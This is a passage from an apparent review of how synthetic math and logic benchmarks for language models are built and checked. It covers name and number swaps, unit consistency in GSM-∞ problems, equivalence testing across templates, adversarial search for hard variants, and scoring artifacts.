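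Hao and colleagues also rewrote each problem so that its setting and answer changed but the plan of the proof did not. Accuracy fell much further on these versions, including for the strongest models. Hao and colleagues attribute this drop to difficulty in carrying a plan over to a new setting. That may be right, but the rewriting can also make the algebra harder, just as larger numbers make arithmetic harder. For example, the best ratio of height to radius in the buoy problem changes from (2/5)√5 to the solution of a cubic equation, about 1.552.

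### When a name carries information

A person's name is only a label in a word problem, but in a question about a famous story it can prompt a model to recall the plot. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama whose characters often insult one another politely. In one task, a model reads a scene and chooses which of four options gives a speaker's real meaning.

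The researchers renamed the characters in 508 questions twice, using a different set of names each time, and kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships. The table shows accuracy on the original questions and the average for the two renamed versions.

| Model | Original names | New names | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9% | 58.2% | −9.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5% | 52.7% | −3.8 |
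| Qwen3-8B | 36.2% | 32.5% | −3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 58.3% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on questions about the drama | 63.4% | 64.1% | +0.7 |

Qwen3.8-Max lost the equivalent of about 50 questions. The original names may have prompted it to recall the plot or published discussions of the scene. The drop could understate the role of memory, since a model might still recognize a well-known scene from its dialogue.

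However, the experiment doesn't establish that memory was the cause. New names can make a scene harder to follow or remove hints that the old ones contained. Memory also doesn't easily explain why the specially trained model did not depend on the names, since it had recently learned from scenes with the same cast. Its training may have taught it to rely on the dialogue. A more direct test would withhold the scene and ask the questions once with the old names and once with the new ones. If the old names gave higher accuracy, the model would have to be using what it remembered about the characters.

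### Rules for designing swaps

A generator should draw all its names from one fixed pool, so that no set of variants has stranger names than another. The pool should leave out famous people and characters, and each name should fit the pronouns in the problem. The generator should reject any name that the problem already uses for something else, as Hao and colleagues did with variables.

Changing numbers takes more care. The designer should draw each number from a range that includes the original value and keeps the new values about the same size. For the toy problem, Ivanova and colleagues suggest 4 to 40 bouncy balls instead of 85 to 200. The designer should then check how the distributions of numbers in the text and of intermediate results compare between the original and new problems. Matching the number of digits may not be enough, since they found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct made more mistakes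 when an addition required more carrying, even with numbers of the same length. If the benchmark isn't meant to test arithmetic, the model can submit a program or an expression instead of a final number.

Researchers should report separate scores for the original problems, new names, new numbers, and both changes together, as MGSM-Pro does. GPT-4.1 lost 14.0 points when both changed, 0.4 from the names and 13.6 from the numbers, so the next step would be to examine the model's arithmetic. Showing that new names have no effect would take an equivalence test, even when the loss is small.

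Each template needs several variants, because a single one can be unusually easy or hard. Xu and colleagues recommend at least five. When they ranked 18 models on problems with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, using five variants instead of three roughly halved the margins of error. Increasing the number from five to ten changed the order of only two models.

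## What does unit consistency require of a generated problem?

Suppose an aviary has 4 adult birds, with an average of 2 chicks per adult. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8 chicks. Adding them gives 6, which has no meaning because it counts neither adults nor chicks.

Unit consistency requires that quantities set equal, added or compared have the same unit. It rules out, for example, adding a number of adult birds to a number of chicks per adult. Suppose a keeper has 4 adults with 2 chicks each. Multiplying gives 8 chicks, and counting the chicks in pairs gives 4 × 1 = 4 pairs, which is still 8 chicks. But the sum changes from 4 + 2 = 6 to 4 + 1 = 5, although the birds are the same.

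### Why random graphs mix units

A graph generator picks the inputs of each quantity at random, and the arithmetic works whatever the numbers stand for, so it can add a number of birds to a birth rate. A person writing a word problem has little reason to combine such quantities, because they usually start from a situation. Ye and colleagues print an easy iGSM problem in which the number of film studios at a school is 5 times the sum of the backpacks in each film studio and the daypacks in each dance studio. The number of rooms therefore depends on numbers of bags per room.

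Zhou and colleagues wanted to restrict GSM-∞'s random graphs as little as possible, so their templates treat a number of penguins and a rate of children per penguin as plain numbers in a common unit.

Sentences that equate such quantities can still be clear. "Tom's age in years equals the number of chairs in the room" is odd, but its meaning is definite because it compares two numbers. GSM-∞'s sentences have the same form, so its problems have well-defined answers. The issue mainly affects the Hard set, because the Medium set has counts but no rates.

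### The Hard example

The published Hard problem has twelve sentences and asks for the average number of newborn children per adult eagle in Bundle Ranch. The solution uses three of the sentences and one inferred total.

| Step | Quantity | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult eagles in Hamilton Farm | 3 | Count |
| 2 | All adult animals in Hamilton Farm | 3, because the problem mentions no others there | Count |
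| 3 | Newborn children per adult parrot in Bundle Ranch | 3, set equal to the total in step 2 | Rate |
| 4 | Newborn children per adult eagle in Bundle Ranch | 3 + 3 = 6 | Rate |

Step 3 takes the number of adult animals on Hamilton Farm, which is three, and uses it as the number of children per parrot on another farm. This equality also depends on the unit. If we count adults in pairs, Hamilton Farm has 1.5 pairs, while each pair of parrots has 6 children.

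One of the irrelevant sentences adds rates to counts. It sets the number of children per eagle in South Zoo to 11, the sum of the 4 blue jays in Bundle Ranch, their 2 children per adult, the 2 parrots, and the parrots' 3 children per adult.

Six of the twelve sentences equate a count with a rate or add the two, though the solver needs only one of these six. Judging by this example, GSM-∞'s rule is less strict than dimensional analysis, the standard check in physics that both sides of an equation have the same units.

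### A strict checker

A stricter generator could attach two exponents to each node of the graph, one for adults and one for children. An exponent of −1 means "per".

| Quantity | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adult birds | 1 | 0 |
| Newborn children per adult | −1 | 1 |
| Total newborn children | 0 | 1 |
| A multiplier, as in "2 times" | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying two quantities adds the exponents of their units, and dividing subtracts them. Quantities that are added, subtracted or set equal in a sentence must have identical unit exponents. The number in a phrase like "3 more than" takes the unit of the quantity it modifies.

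For the aviary, multiplying adults by chicks per adult adds their exponents, and (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1), which are the exponents for a number of children. The checker rejects adding the two quantities themselves because their exponents differ. In the Hard example, it accepts step 4, which adds 3 to a rate to get another rate, but rejects step 3, which equates a quantity with exponents (−1, 1) to one with exponents (1, 0).

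The generator could repair step 3 by setting the parrots' rate equal to another rate, such as the blue jays' 2 children per adult. The answer would then be 3 + 2 = 5. The repaired problem is also shorter, because the solver no longer has to infer the total for Hamilton Farm.

The designer has to choose how finely to divide the units. If eagles and owls had separate units, the checker would reject the sum of eagles and owls, but GSM-∞ needs such sums for its implicit additions.

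The main drawback of strict checking is that it permits fewer graphs. The Hard example defines six counts and six rates. A generator defining a new count as the sum of two of these quantities could choose from 66 pairs without the checker and 15 with it. For a sum of three, the number of choices falls from 220 to 20.

If the generator draws a whole graph and then checks its units, it rejects long problems most often. If counts and rates were equally common and each link in a chain joined two quantities at random, a chain of 30 links would pass about once in a billion attempts. The generator would have to choose inputs with matching units at every step instead.

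Strict checking might also make the noise easier to filter out. A rate could then depend on counts only through multiplication or division, as when dividing the number of children by the number of adults gives children per adult. In a problem about rates, a model could therefore ignore many sentences about counts without tracing how they connect to the question.

### Earlier uses of units

Researchers recorded units in graphs well before GSM-∞, but to solve problems rather than generate them. *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (Roy and Roth, 2016) gives an example in which Isabel picks 66 flowers for bouquets of 8, but 10 flowers wilt, and the solver must find how many bouquets she can still make.

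Their graph has a node for each number and one for the question. An edge marks 66 and 10 as having the same unit, flowers, so a solver may add or subtract them. The 8 is a rate, flowers per bouquet, and another edge links its "per bouquet" part to the question, which asks for bouquets. That second edge indicates division, and the answer is (66 − 10)/8 = 7.

When Roy and Roth added these graphs to an existing solver, its accuracy on 831 problems rose from 79.4% to 81.7%. On a subset of problems with little shared vocabulary, it rose from 63.6% to 68.9%. Most of the gains came from problems where the old solver had chosen operations that did not fit the units. For example, when a girl's hair grew from 18 to 24 inches, the old solver multiplied the two lengths to find the growth.

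*Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2017) expresses knowledge about units as explicit rules. One rule permits multiplication when the unit of one number matches the "per" part of another, as with 5 bags and 4 apples per bag. The paper uses these rules to solve problems, but a generator could use them to decide which operations to allow in a problem's graph.

Another approach is to build problems only from equations whose units are already consistent. *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (Mittra, 2026) does this for physics. The generator links equations that share a variable, such as *F* = *ma* and *S* = *ut* + ½*at*², and stores a unit and a range of values for each variable. The units are consistent by construction, but the generator can combine only equations that someone has entered.

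In one of Mittra's sample problems, a 10 kg truck is moving at 20 m/s when a force of 30 N acts on it for 10 seconds. It accelerates at 30/10 = 3 m/s² and travels 20 × 10 + ½ × 3 × 10² = 350 m. The units are correct, but no real truck weighs 10 kg.

### Plausible quantities

A generator therefore needs separate rules for the size of its numbers. Without them, values in a long chain of calculations can grow quickly, become negative or turn into fractions. As with GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers, this may make the arithmetic harder rather than the reasoning.

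iGSM's arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only remainders, avoids all three problems. Addition, subtraction and multiplication can never produce a value outside the range from 0 to 22, so the generator doesn't have to reject any graph for having a negative or enormous result.

But the values no longer behave like amounts of real things. In the school problem, 17 + 13 equals 7, and a studio with "12 more" than 20 daypacks has 9.

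A smaller modulus also makes guessing easier. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4 on arithmetic modulo 5, and always answering 0 would have been right about 32% of the time.

GSM-∞ uses ordinary arithmetic instead, and requires the values needed for the solution to be positive and have at most three digits. The three-digit limit affects which operations a long problem can contain. Starting from 1, nine doublings give 512, and a tenth gives 1,024, which exceeds the limit. A long chain must therefore rely more on other operations, or use subtraction or division to bring the numbers back down. Long problems may then differ from short ones in their mix of operations as well as their length.

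The unchecked values in the noise can confuse a model because the problem doesn't mark which sentences are irrelevant. If the model calculates that a farm has −10 owls, it may reasonably treat the result as a sign of its own error and start again. Zhou and colleagues noticed that irregular noise values sometimes confused models, and they planned to make the whole graph consistent in a later version.

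Assigning small values first avoids much of this trouble. *Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (2026) describes a generator of school exercises that does so for simultaneous equations. It draws the solution from the whole numbers between −6 and 8 and the coefficients from 2 to 6, then calculates the right-hand sides. For example, if *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, it might produce

2*x* + 3*y* = 12 and 4*x* − 5*y* = 2.

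If the program had drawn the right-hand sides at random, it might have gotten 11 and 3. The solution would then be *x* = 32/11 and *y* = 19/11, which makes the arithmetic needlessly harder.

A word-problem generator could likewise assign the values first, such as 3 eagles and 6 owls, and then write either "twice as many owls as eagles" or "3 more owls than eagles". The values would stay small however long the chain became, although a narrow range would again make the answers easier to guess.

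A program can filter values that come from calculation. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) generates problems for 44 skills in the US school curriculum. One first-grade skill covers addition and subtraction within 20, so for that skill *MathCAMPS* rejects any problem with an intermediate value above 20.

A whole-number requirement should apply to counts but not to averages. *MathDebugger* (2025) includes a prompt for creating faulty problems whose answers should be whole numbers but aren't. Its example, a train with 10 carriages that hold an average of 32.5 passengers each, is sound because an average can be a fraction and the total is 325. With 9 carriages, the total would be 292.5, which is impossible. A generator that records which nodes are counts can require whole numbers only for those nodes.

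### Does the wording match the structure?

A problem can have consistent units and sensible numbers but still describe the wrong calculation. This is unlikely with fixed templates if the designer has checked each sentence pattern, but it is a serious risk when a language model writes the text.

Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn symbolic problems into stories. They checked 245 of the stories by hand and found that 30 (12.2%) no longer matched their symbolic structure. A solver who understood one of these 30 correctly would get a different answer from the one in the key.

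To catch these errors, they used a cycle-consistency check:

1. GPT-4 turns the symbolic problem into a story.
2. GPT-4 translates the story back into symbols without seeing the original.
3. A conventional program solves the recovered problem.
4. If its answer differs from the original answer, the researchers discard the story.

The check removed 25 of the 30 faulty stories and 7 good ones. By these counts, 208 of the remaining 213 stories (97.7%) were faithful. Mishra and colleagues report 210 of 215, which rounds to the same percentage.

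The check compares answers rather than structures, so it can miss an error that leaves the answer unchanged. For example, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4. GPT-4 could also make the same mistake in both directions. If the symbolic form doesn't record units, the check can't detect a unit error such as "4 adults plus 2 chicks per adult", which translates back into 4 + 2.

*Math Word Problem Generation with Mathematical Consistency and Problem Context Constraints* (Wang, Lan and Baraniuk, 2021) had earlier used a similar comparison in training. A second model predicted the equation for each generated problem from its text, and training penalized the generator for mismatches. But the second model recovered the right equation for only 67–77% of human-written problems, depending on the dataset, so a mismatch could come from that model's error rather than a flaw in the problem.

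One published example of a faulty problem, from a model trained without this penalty, left out a unit conversion. The equation multiplied two numbers, but the text gave only the number of quarters Joan had saved and asked how many cents she had. The solver had to know that a quarter is worth 25 cents.

### Do unit errors lower accuracy?

No study appears to have directly tested how mixed units in generated problems affect accuracy. Comparing GSM-∞'s Medium and Hard sets would not settle the question, because the Hard set also introduces implicit multiplication.

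The closest evidence on faulty units concerns whether models notice them. It comes from *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study with the walk to school. The paper first tested models on short statements with unit errors, such as treating grams as a unit of length. GPT-4 recognized 96.6% of the errors, and GPT-3.5 recognized all of them.

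The models noticed fewer faults when they had to solve a problem. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 flagged or corrected 74.6% of 150 unreasonable problems, and GPT-3.5 only 32.6%. When the prompt told them to examine the problem critically first, the figures rose to 94.6% and 88.0%. Unit errors were only one of the five kinds of fault in these problems, and the models are now old. GSM-∞ problems also differ in that they have a definite answer despite their mixed units, so a model that objects to the units would be marked wrong.

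Other experiments use valid conversions, which test a different skill. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. In one problem, Larry jogs for 240 minutes, and the question asks for hours. The altered solution gave the total as 14,400 seconds, which is correct but requires a different conversion. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy after such changes. Some of the loss may come from the larger numbers.

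*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested models on problems that wrote the same quantity in different forms, including decimals, fractions, percentages and exactly converted units. Five open-weight models answered 96.9–99.6% of the prompts correctly overall, but Mistral Small 4 scored only 69.9% on those with converted units. It gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten, as if it had confused meters with kilometers. A generator should therefore use one unit for each kind of quantity, unless its designer wants to test conversion.

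To test mixed units directly, an experimenter could take Hard problems that, like the published one, don't require multiplying counts by rates, and replace every rate with a count while keeping each graph and its numbers. For example, "the average number of newborn children per adult parrot in Bundle Ranch" could become "the number of adult parrots in the northern enclosure of Fern Valley". Every sentence would then pass the strict checker, and the calculation would be the same. The new names should be about as long as the old ones, since shorter names could raise accuracy by making the problem easier to read.

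## How can one show that results do not depend on the template?

A generator that controls phrasing, knowledge, names and units still has to put each graph into particular words. Results are independent of the template if scores stay the same, within a stated margin, when a different template puts the same graphs into words. For example, a model that solves 60% of a set of problems about zoos would also solve about 60% of the same problems if they were about schools.

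### The template comparison in GSM-∞

Zhou and colleagues checked whether GSM-∞'s zoo, school and film-festival templates were interchangeable by testing Llama 3.1 8B on each template separately, with equal numbers of forward and reverse problems at every operation count. They plotted accuracy for each template and judged the three curves consistent, with minor fluctuations at particular operation counts.

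This makes a very large difference between the templates unlikely for this model. If school problems had been 40 points harder than zoo problems, the curves would have been visibly separated. A difference of 5 points could easily have escaped notice, and Zhou and colleagues report neither a statistical test nor the number of problems used for each curve.

The result may not hold for stronger models. Llama 3.1 8B had the second-lowest average score of the 18 models on the main benchmark, and its accuracy on Hard problems fell below 10% at 17 operations. Testing it therefore can't show whether wording matters in problems with 60 operations, more than half of which o3-mini still solved.

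The three templates also share a stiff sentence pattern. If this pattern lowers a model's accuracy, it will do so in all three, and comparing them will show no difference.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 zoo problems and 47 of 100 different school problems. The difference is 5 points, but each score depends partly on which problems the generator happened to draw. At about 50% accuracy, the 95% interval for the difference is

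±1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = ±0.14, or ±14 points.

The true difference could plausibly range from 9 points in favor of schools to 19 points in favor of zoos. This range includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes differences large enough to matter, so the result does not show that the templates are equally hard.

An equivalence test assumes that two templates give meaningfully different scores unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be harmless, say 5 points. The usual method, known as two one-sided tests, is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −5 and +5. With 100 problems per template, the interval extends about 12 points either side of the measured difference, so the test would fail even if the two scores were identical.

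The number of problems needed per template is approximately

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *d*²

where *p* is the accuracy and *d* is the margin. The 1.645 allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. The 1.282 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will succeed 80% of the time if the templates really are equally hard. For *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, *n* is about 1,700. If the true difference is 2 points instead of zero, the requirement rises to about 3,400, because less of the margin is left for chance.

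Averaging over many operation counts makes these numbers easier to reach. With 100 problems at each count from 2 to 17, every template has 1,600 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy is at most ±3.5 points. The GSM-∞ comparison may therefore be fairly informative about average accuracy, depending on how many problems it used, even though chance alone could produce 10-point fluctuations at a single operation count. But an average can hide a template that is easier for short problems and harder for long ones.

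### Wording the same graphs in every template

The calculation above assumes that each template has its own set of graphs. If one set happens to contain harder graphs, its template will look harder. A better method is to generate one set of graphs and express every graph in every template, keeping the numbers and the order of the sentences the same.

Suppose a model receives each of 100 graphs both as a zoo problem and as a school problem. It solves 40 graphs in both versions, 40 in neither, 11 only as zoo problems and 9 only as school problems, so its scores are 51% and 49%. Only the 20 graphs with different outcomes show a difference between the templates. Comparing the two versions graph by graph, instead of treating the scores as independent, narrows the 95% interval for the difference from ±14 points to about ±9.

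In the formula for *n*, the share of graphs whose outcomes differ between templates replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when accuracy is 50%. If outcomes differ on 20% of the graphs, showing equivalence within 5 points takes about 690 graphs instead of 1,700 problems per template. If they differ on 10%, it takes about 340.

Some of these differences arise because many models choose their words partly at random, so they may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Running each version several times shows how often the outcome changes when the text stays the same. If outcomes differ on 20% of graphs between templates and on 18% between two runs of the same template, the wording accounts for very little of the difference.

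### A fuller design

A crossed design extends this idea to several templates and models, with every model attempting every graph in every template. At least one template should come from a different writer and use different sentence patterns. The graphs should include operation counts near the middle of each model's accuracy curve, where a difference is easiest to see.

The design should also include a version without a story. GSM-∞'s Symbolic set can't fill this role, because it asks which variables have a given value. A matched version of the eagle problem would keep the original question and could read: "A equals 2 times B. B equals 3. T equals A plus B. What is T?" (The two irrelevant sentences would also need letters.)

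However, "T equals A plus B" states an addition that the solver has to infer in the zoo version. The researcher therefore needs a second zoo version that states the addition just as explicitly. Comparing the two zoo versions measures the effect of having to infer the addition, and comparing the explicit zoo version with the letter version measures the effect of the story.

The average gap between templates, the spread of each model's scores, and any change in the ranking of the models are all worth reporting. The average gap alone is not enough, as these invented scores show.

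| Model | Zoo | School | Festival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| C | 40% | 41% | 39% |

Which model scores highest depends on the template, even though the average over the three models is similar for zoos (52.3%), schools (53.3%) and festivals (52.3%). Model A is best at zoo and festival problems, while model B is best at school problems.

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes such changes:

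ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

where *K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks in two templates. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Here the zoo and school rankings give 1 − 6 × 2/24 = 0.5. With so few models, a single swap has a large effect, which is a good reason to test more of them. A mixed-effects model, like the one applied to GSM-Symbolic, can estimate whether such a swap is larger than chance would produce.

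Adding problems does not make up for having few templates. If a researcher treats three templates as a sample of all the templates that someone might have written, the true standard deviation between templates could be anywhere from about half to six times the observed one. With 12 templates, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.7 times. (Both figures are 95% intervals and assume that template effects follow a normal distribution.)

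### Fixed templates and stories written by a language model

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, February 2026) comes close to this design for logic problems. It uses 2-SAT, in which each condition requires at least one of two statements to be true. The solver must decide whether all the conditions can hold together and, if so, give values that satisfy them.

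Six templates express the same formulas in words. One has almost no story: "Either A is false or B is true (or both)." The others are about red and blue teams, party guests, lights in rooms, doors, and people who may hold a letter. The question is equivalent in every template.

The six templates gave similar results for the four open models, which included GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B. The problems were hard enough for a difference to show, as GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified 95% of the contradictory formulas with 10 conditions but only 40% of those with 100. The team template leaves out the words "or both", so a model could have read its conditions as ruling out both statements being true. The similar scores suggest that this rarely happened.

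The study has no equivalence test. Each setting uses only 10 formulas, so for one model at one size, a single answer moves a template's score by 10 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence against large template effects than against small ones.

For solvable formulas, Es-sebbani and colleagues compared templates by whether the model's values satisfied every condition. Llama 3.3 70B said that a solution existed for 88.3% of the contradictory formulas, so it would score well on yes-or-no answers for solvable formulas however they were worded. On one kind of solvable formula with 100 conditions, it gave the right yes-or-no answer every time but found working values only 1.7% of the time. Comparing templates by the yes-or-no answers would have shown perfect agreement because of the model's tendency to say that a solution exists.

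When a language model wrote the text, accuracy was about 25 points lower than with the templates at similar numbers of conditions. That model turned each condition into a clue of two or three sentences in a detective, spy or heist story. For example, a clue might have to convey that the butler is innocent, the detective is the murderer, or both. Detective stories were the hardest and heist stories the easiest.

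Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to difficulty reading the stories, which add distracting detail and hide the logical form, making the conditions harder for models to extract. They report that models can recover the formula when explicitly told to. This explanation is plausible because the same models could solve formulas of the same kind and size in template form.

Unfaithful wording could also contribute. To check each clue, a language model identified the two characters or objects and chose which of two states the clue gave each one. If its answers did not match the original condition, the system rewrote the clue, and after three failed attempts it used a plain template sentence. About 95% of the clues passed at the first attempt.

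This check does not test for "or". A clue stating that the butler is innocent and the detective is the murderer would pass, although it is much stronger than the intended condition. The check is also a poor fit for a correct clue, since an "or" statement doesn't assert either half on its own.

Even rare errors add up in a long problem. If 1 clue in 100 were wrong, a story with 50 clues would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Some of these errors would change the answer. In the contradictory formulas, every condition in the core is necessary for the contradiction, so weakening one can make the problem solvable. A model that read the story correctly would then be marked wrong.

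The longer text may also affect reasoning. Es-sebbani and colleagues counted any answer cut off by the output limit as wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit its limit in 30.5% of responses, while GPT-OSS-120B never did. If stories lead to longer responses, some models will lose points by running out of space. The story and template prompts also gave different instructions about the answer.

A follow-up experiment could separate these causes by having the model list the conditions before solving the problem.

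| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The list is correct, but the answer is wrong | Reasoning |
| The list is wrong, but human readers recover the original conditions | Reading |
| Human readers also recover different conditions | Unfaithful wording |

To measure the effect of length alone, the researcher could add two irrelevant sentences of atmosphere to each template sentence.

A model can score similarly across templates and still be sensitive to other aspects of presentation, such as the order of the conditions. When Es-sebbani and colleagues shuffled the conditions without changing their wording, accuracy changed significantly for all four kinds of formula in that test, and for one kind it improved. A comparison of templates therefore has to keep the order of the sentences fixed.

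### Strange words in ordinary sentences

A narrower test keeps the sentences and changes only some of the words. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave models short stories about someone tidying a room. The person might put a key in a basket and later move it to a box, and the model had to say where the key was. The hardest stories involved four objects and four locations.

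The objects were ordinary, such as a key or a ring; improbable, such as a volcano, a squid or happiness; or invented words, such as "kel" or "rint". If a model guesses that a key is in a box because keys are often in boxes, it should do worse when the object is a "kel".

Accuracy with the unusual objects stayed within 3 points of accuracy with ordinary ones, both for small models and for two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The change did affect the probabilities the models assigned to the stories, which were at least 10¹⁷ times lower for those with invented words.

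Drożdż and Heilbron did not run an equivalence test. Each model received 50 stories for each of 11 combinations of complexity and object position, or 550 per task. If each kind of word had 550 stories and accuracy was around 80%, the 90% interval for a difference in accuracy between two kinds would be about ±4 points. An observed difference of 3 points would then be compatible with a true difference as large as 7 points.

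Some of the models' scores also had little room to change. The two largest models scored close to 100% with ordinary words, and the smallest scored 53.5% on a task where guessing would give 50%. The models in between provide better evidence.

These results differ from those of the planning experiments, where meaningless strings lowered scores considerably, but the tasks also differ. The tidying stories keep the ordinary meanings of verbs such as "move" and "put", the invented words are short and easy to tell apart, and the answer is always a familiar location such as "box". A model never has to learn what an action does from a formal rule or copy a long string into its answer. The study therefore supports the claim that results do not depend on object names in simple stories, rather than the broader claim that they do not depend on the template.

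### Searching for the hardest variants

The tests described so far compare average scores. A model can have the same average on two templates and still fail badly on particular combinations of words and numbers, which a random sample may miss. *LPDS* ("logic-preserving difficulty scaling"; Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for such combinations.

The experiments mainly used the 100 templates of GSM-Symbolic. In one template, a cook peels and sautés food at given rates. If she peels 8 onions a minute and sautés 40 in 12 minutes, 160 onions take 160/8 + (160/40) × 12 = 68 minutes. The search can change the cook's name, the food and the numbers, but the steps stay the same.

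To estimate how difficult a variant is for a model, Mondorf and colleagues compare the model's response with up to 200 of its correct responses to other variants of the template. They average the model's internal representation over the response to get a list of numbers, *h*, and calculate

distance = (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)

where μ is the mean of *h* over the correct responses and Σ describes how *h* varies among them. A large distance means that the response is unlike the correct ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, if one picks a wrong and a correct response to variants of the same template, the wrong one has the larger distance about 80% of the time.

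The search then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with one variant and creates many others, mostly by changing one name, object or number at a time.
2. A quick estimate based on the problem text narrows these to 16 candidates.
3. The model answers the candidates, and the program calculates their distances.
4. The program keeps the 16 variants with the largest distances found so far and repeats the process from each of them, for 15 rounds in all.

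After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's median accuracy on the variants the search kept was 0%. The table shows how much lower accuracy was than on the original GSM8K problems, both for all the variants explored and for an equal number of random ones.

| Model | Drop on random variants | Drop on variants from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

The search produced drops up to five times as large as random sampling did. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% on the variants from the search. All the models tested are open and were already old when the study appeared in May 2026.

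The search also changes the numbers, so the larger drops can't be attributed to wording alone. Mondorf and colleagues observed that responses at medium distances typically contained small arithmetic errors, which fits the earlier evidence that new numbers hurt performance more than new names.

The search also selects variants partly because the model answered them badly, so even random mistakes would produce a set with very low accuracy. A researcher could rerun the selected variants with some randomness in the answers, or give them to a different model; failures that persist would point to a real weakness.

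With these precautions, the method could test template independence much more strictly. The researcher would fix the graph and all its numbers and let the search change only the template and the names. If even the worst wording it found lowered the score by only a few points on a rerun, that would be better evidence than three similar curves.

### Differences created by scoring

A template can also appear to change a model's accuracy when it only changes how the model writes its answer. Suppose a scoring program takes the last number in a response as the answer. For the eagle problem, "3 eagles and 6 owls make 9 animals" counts as correct, but "There are 9 animals: 3 eagles and 6 owls" counts as wrong because the last number is 6. A template that prompts the second style more often will have a lower score even if the model reasons equally well.

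Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. They compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model that judged whether each response matched the correct answer.

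On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, as the average Spearman correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The multiple-choice comparison changes more than the scoring. The conventional method uses the probability that the model assigns to each option, whereas the judge scores a response that the model has written freely. NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in a few words, gives a fairer comparison. The conventional score there measures how many words a written answer shares with the reference, so "fifty years" gets only partial credit when the reference is "50 years". Replacing this score with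 the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the judge raised correlations only from 0.959 to 0.965. The conventional scoring program for MATH already recognizes equivalent expressions, so it missed few correct answers. Scoring is therefore unlikely to explain large template effects on problems whose answer is a single, clearly marked number.

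Better scoring does not remove every effect of the prompt either. Human annotators judged one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions, and on 32% of those from MATH, even though the overall MATH scores were stable. Gains and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out, as they did with paraphrases of GSM8K problems.

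The Medium and Hard sets of GSM-∞ carry little risk of this kind if the prompt fixes the form of the final answer, because that answer is one number. The Symbolic set carries more risk because the correct answer can be a list of several variable names, which a model may write in many ways. In either case, a researcher who finds a gap between templates should first rescore a sample of the responses by hand. If the gap disappears, the researcher should change the scoring program rather than the template.

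## What is lost when everyday language and knowledge are removed?

A model's score can stay the same across many templates and still be a poor predictor of how it does on ordinary word problems, because all the templates may leave out the same things. Generated problems usually have repetitive sentences, describe implausible situations, and require little common sense. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and the clearest dispute concerns iGSM, the generator that GSM-∞ builds on.

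### Davis's criticism of iGSM

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024) that experiments on iGSM can't show how AI systems handle real word problems. He had three main complaints about the iGSM problems.

Removing everyday language and knowledge can produce problems that make no sense. For example, an iGSM sentence may set the number of ice creams in a supermarket to 13 more than the difference between the number of supermarkets in a district and the number of grapes in a Parmesan cheese. Better grammar would not fix this, because nobody would relate these quantities.

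Davis also disputed the claim that the dataset is "highly diverse". Ye and colleagues had estimated that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns. If each operation offers *b* choices, then

*b*¹⁵ = 7 × 10⁹, so *b* ≈ 4.5.

(Davis gives 3.9, apparently a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Four or five choices per step is very few compared with ordinary language. Davis estimates that more than 10⁴⁸ 15-word English sentences state numerical facts about collections of things.

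These figures measure different kinds of diversity. Ye and colleagues counted calculations and ignored wording because they wanted to show that a small model could not memorize every pattern. For that purpose, 7 billion patterns are enough, while GSM8K, with roughly 7,500 training problems, can't contain more than that many. But Davis is right about the language, since nearly every iGSM sentence has the form "The number of each X's Y equals..."

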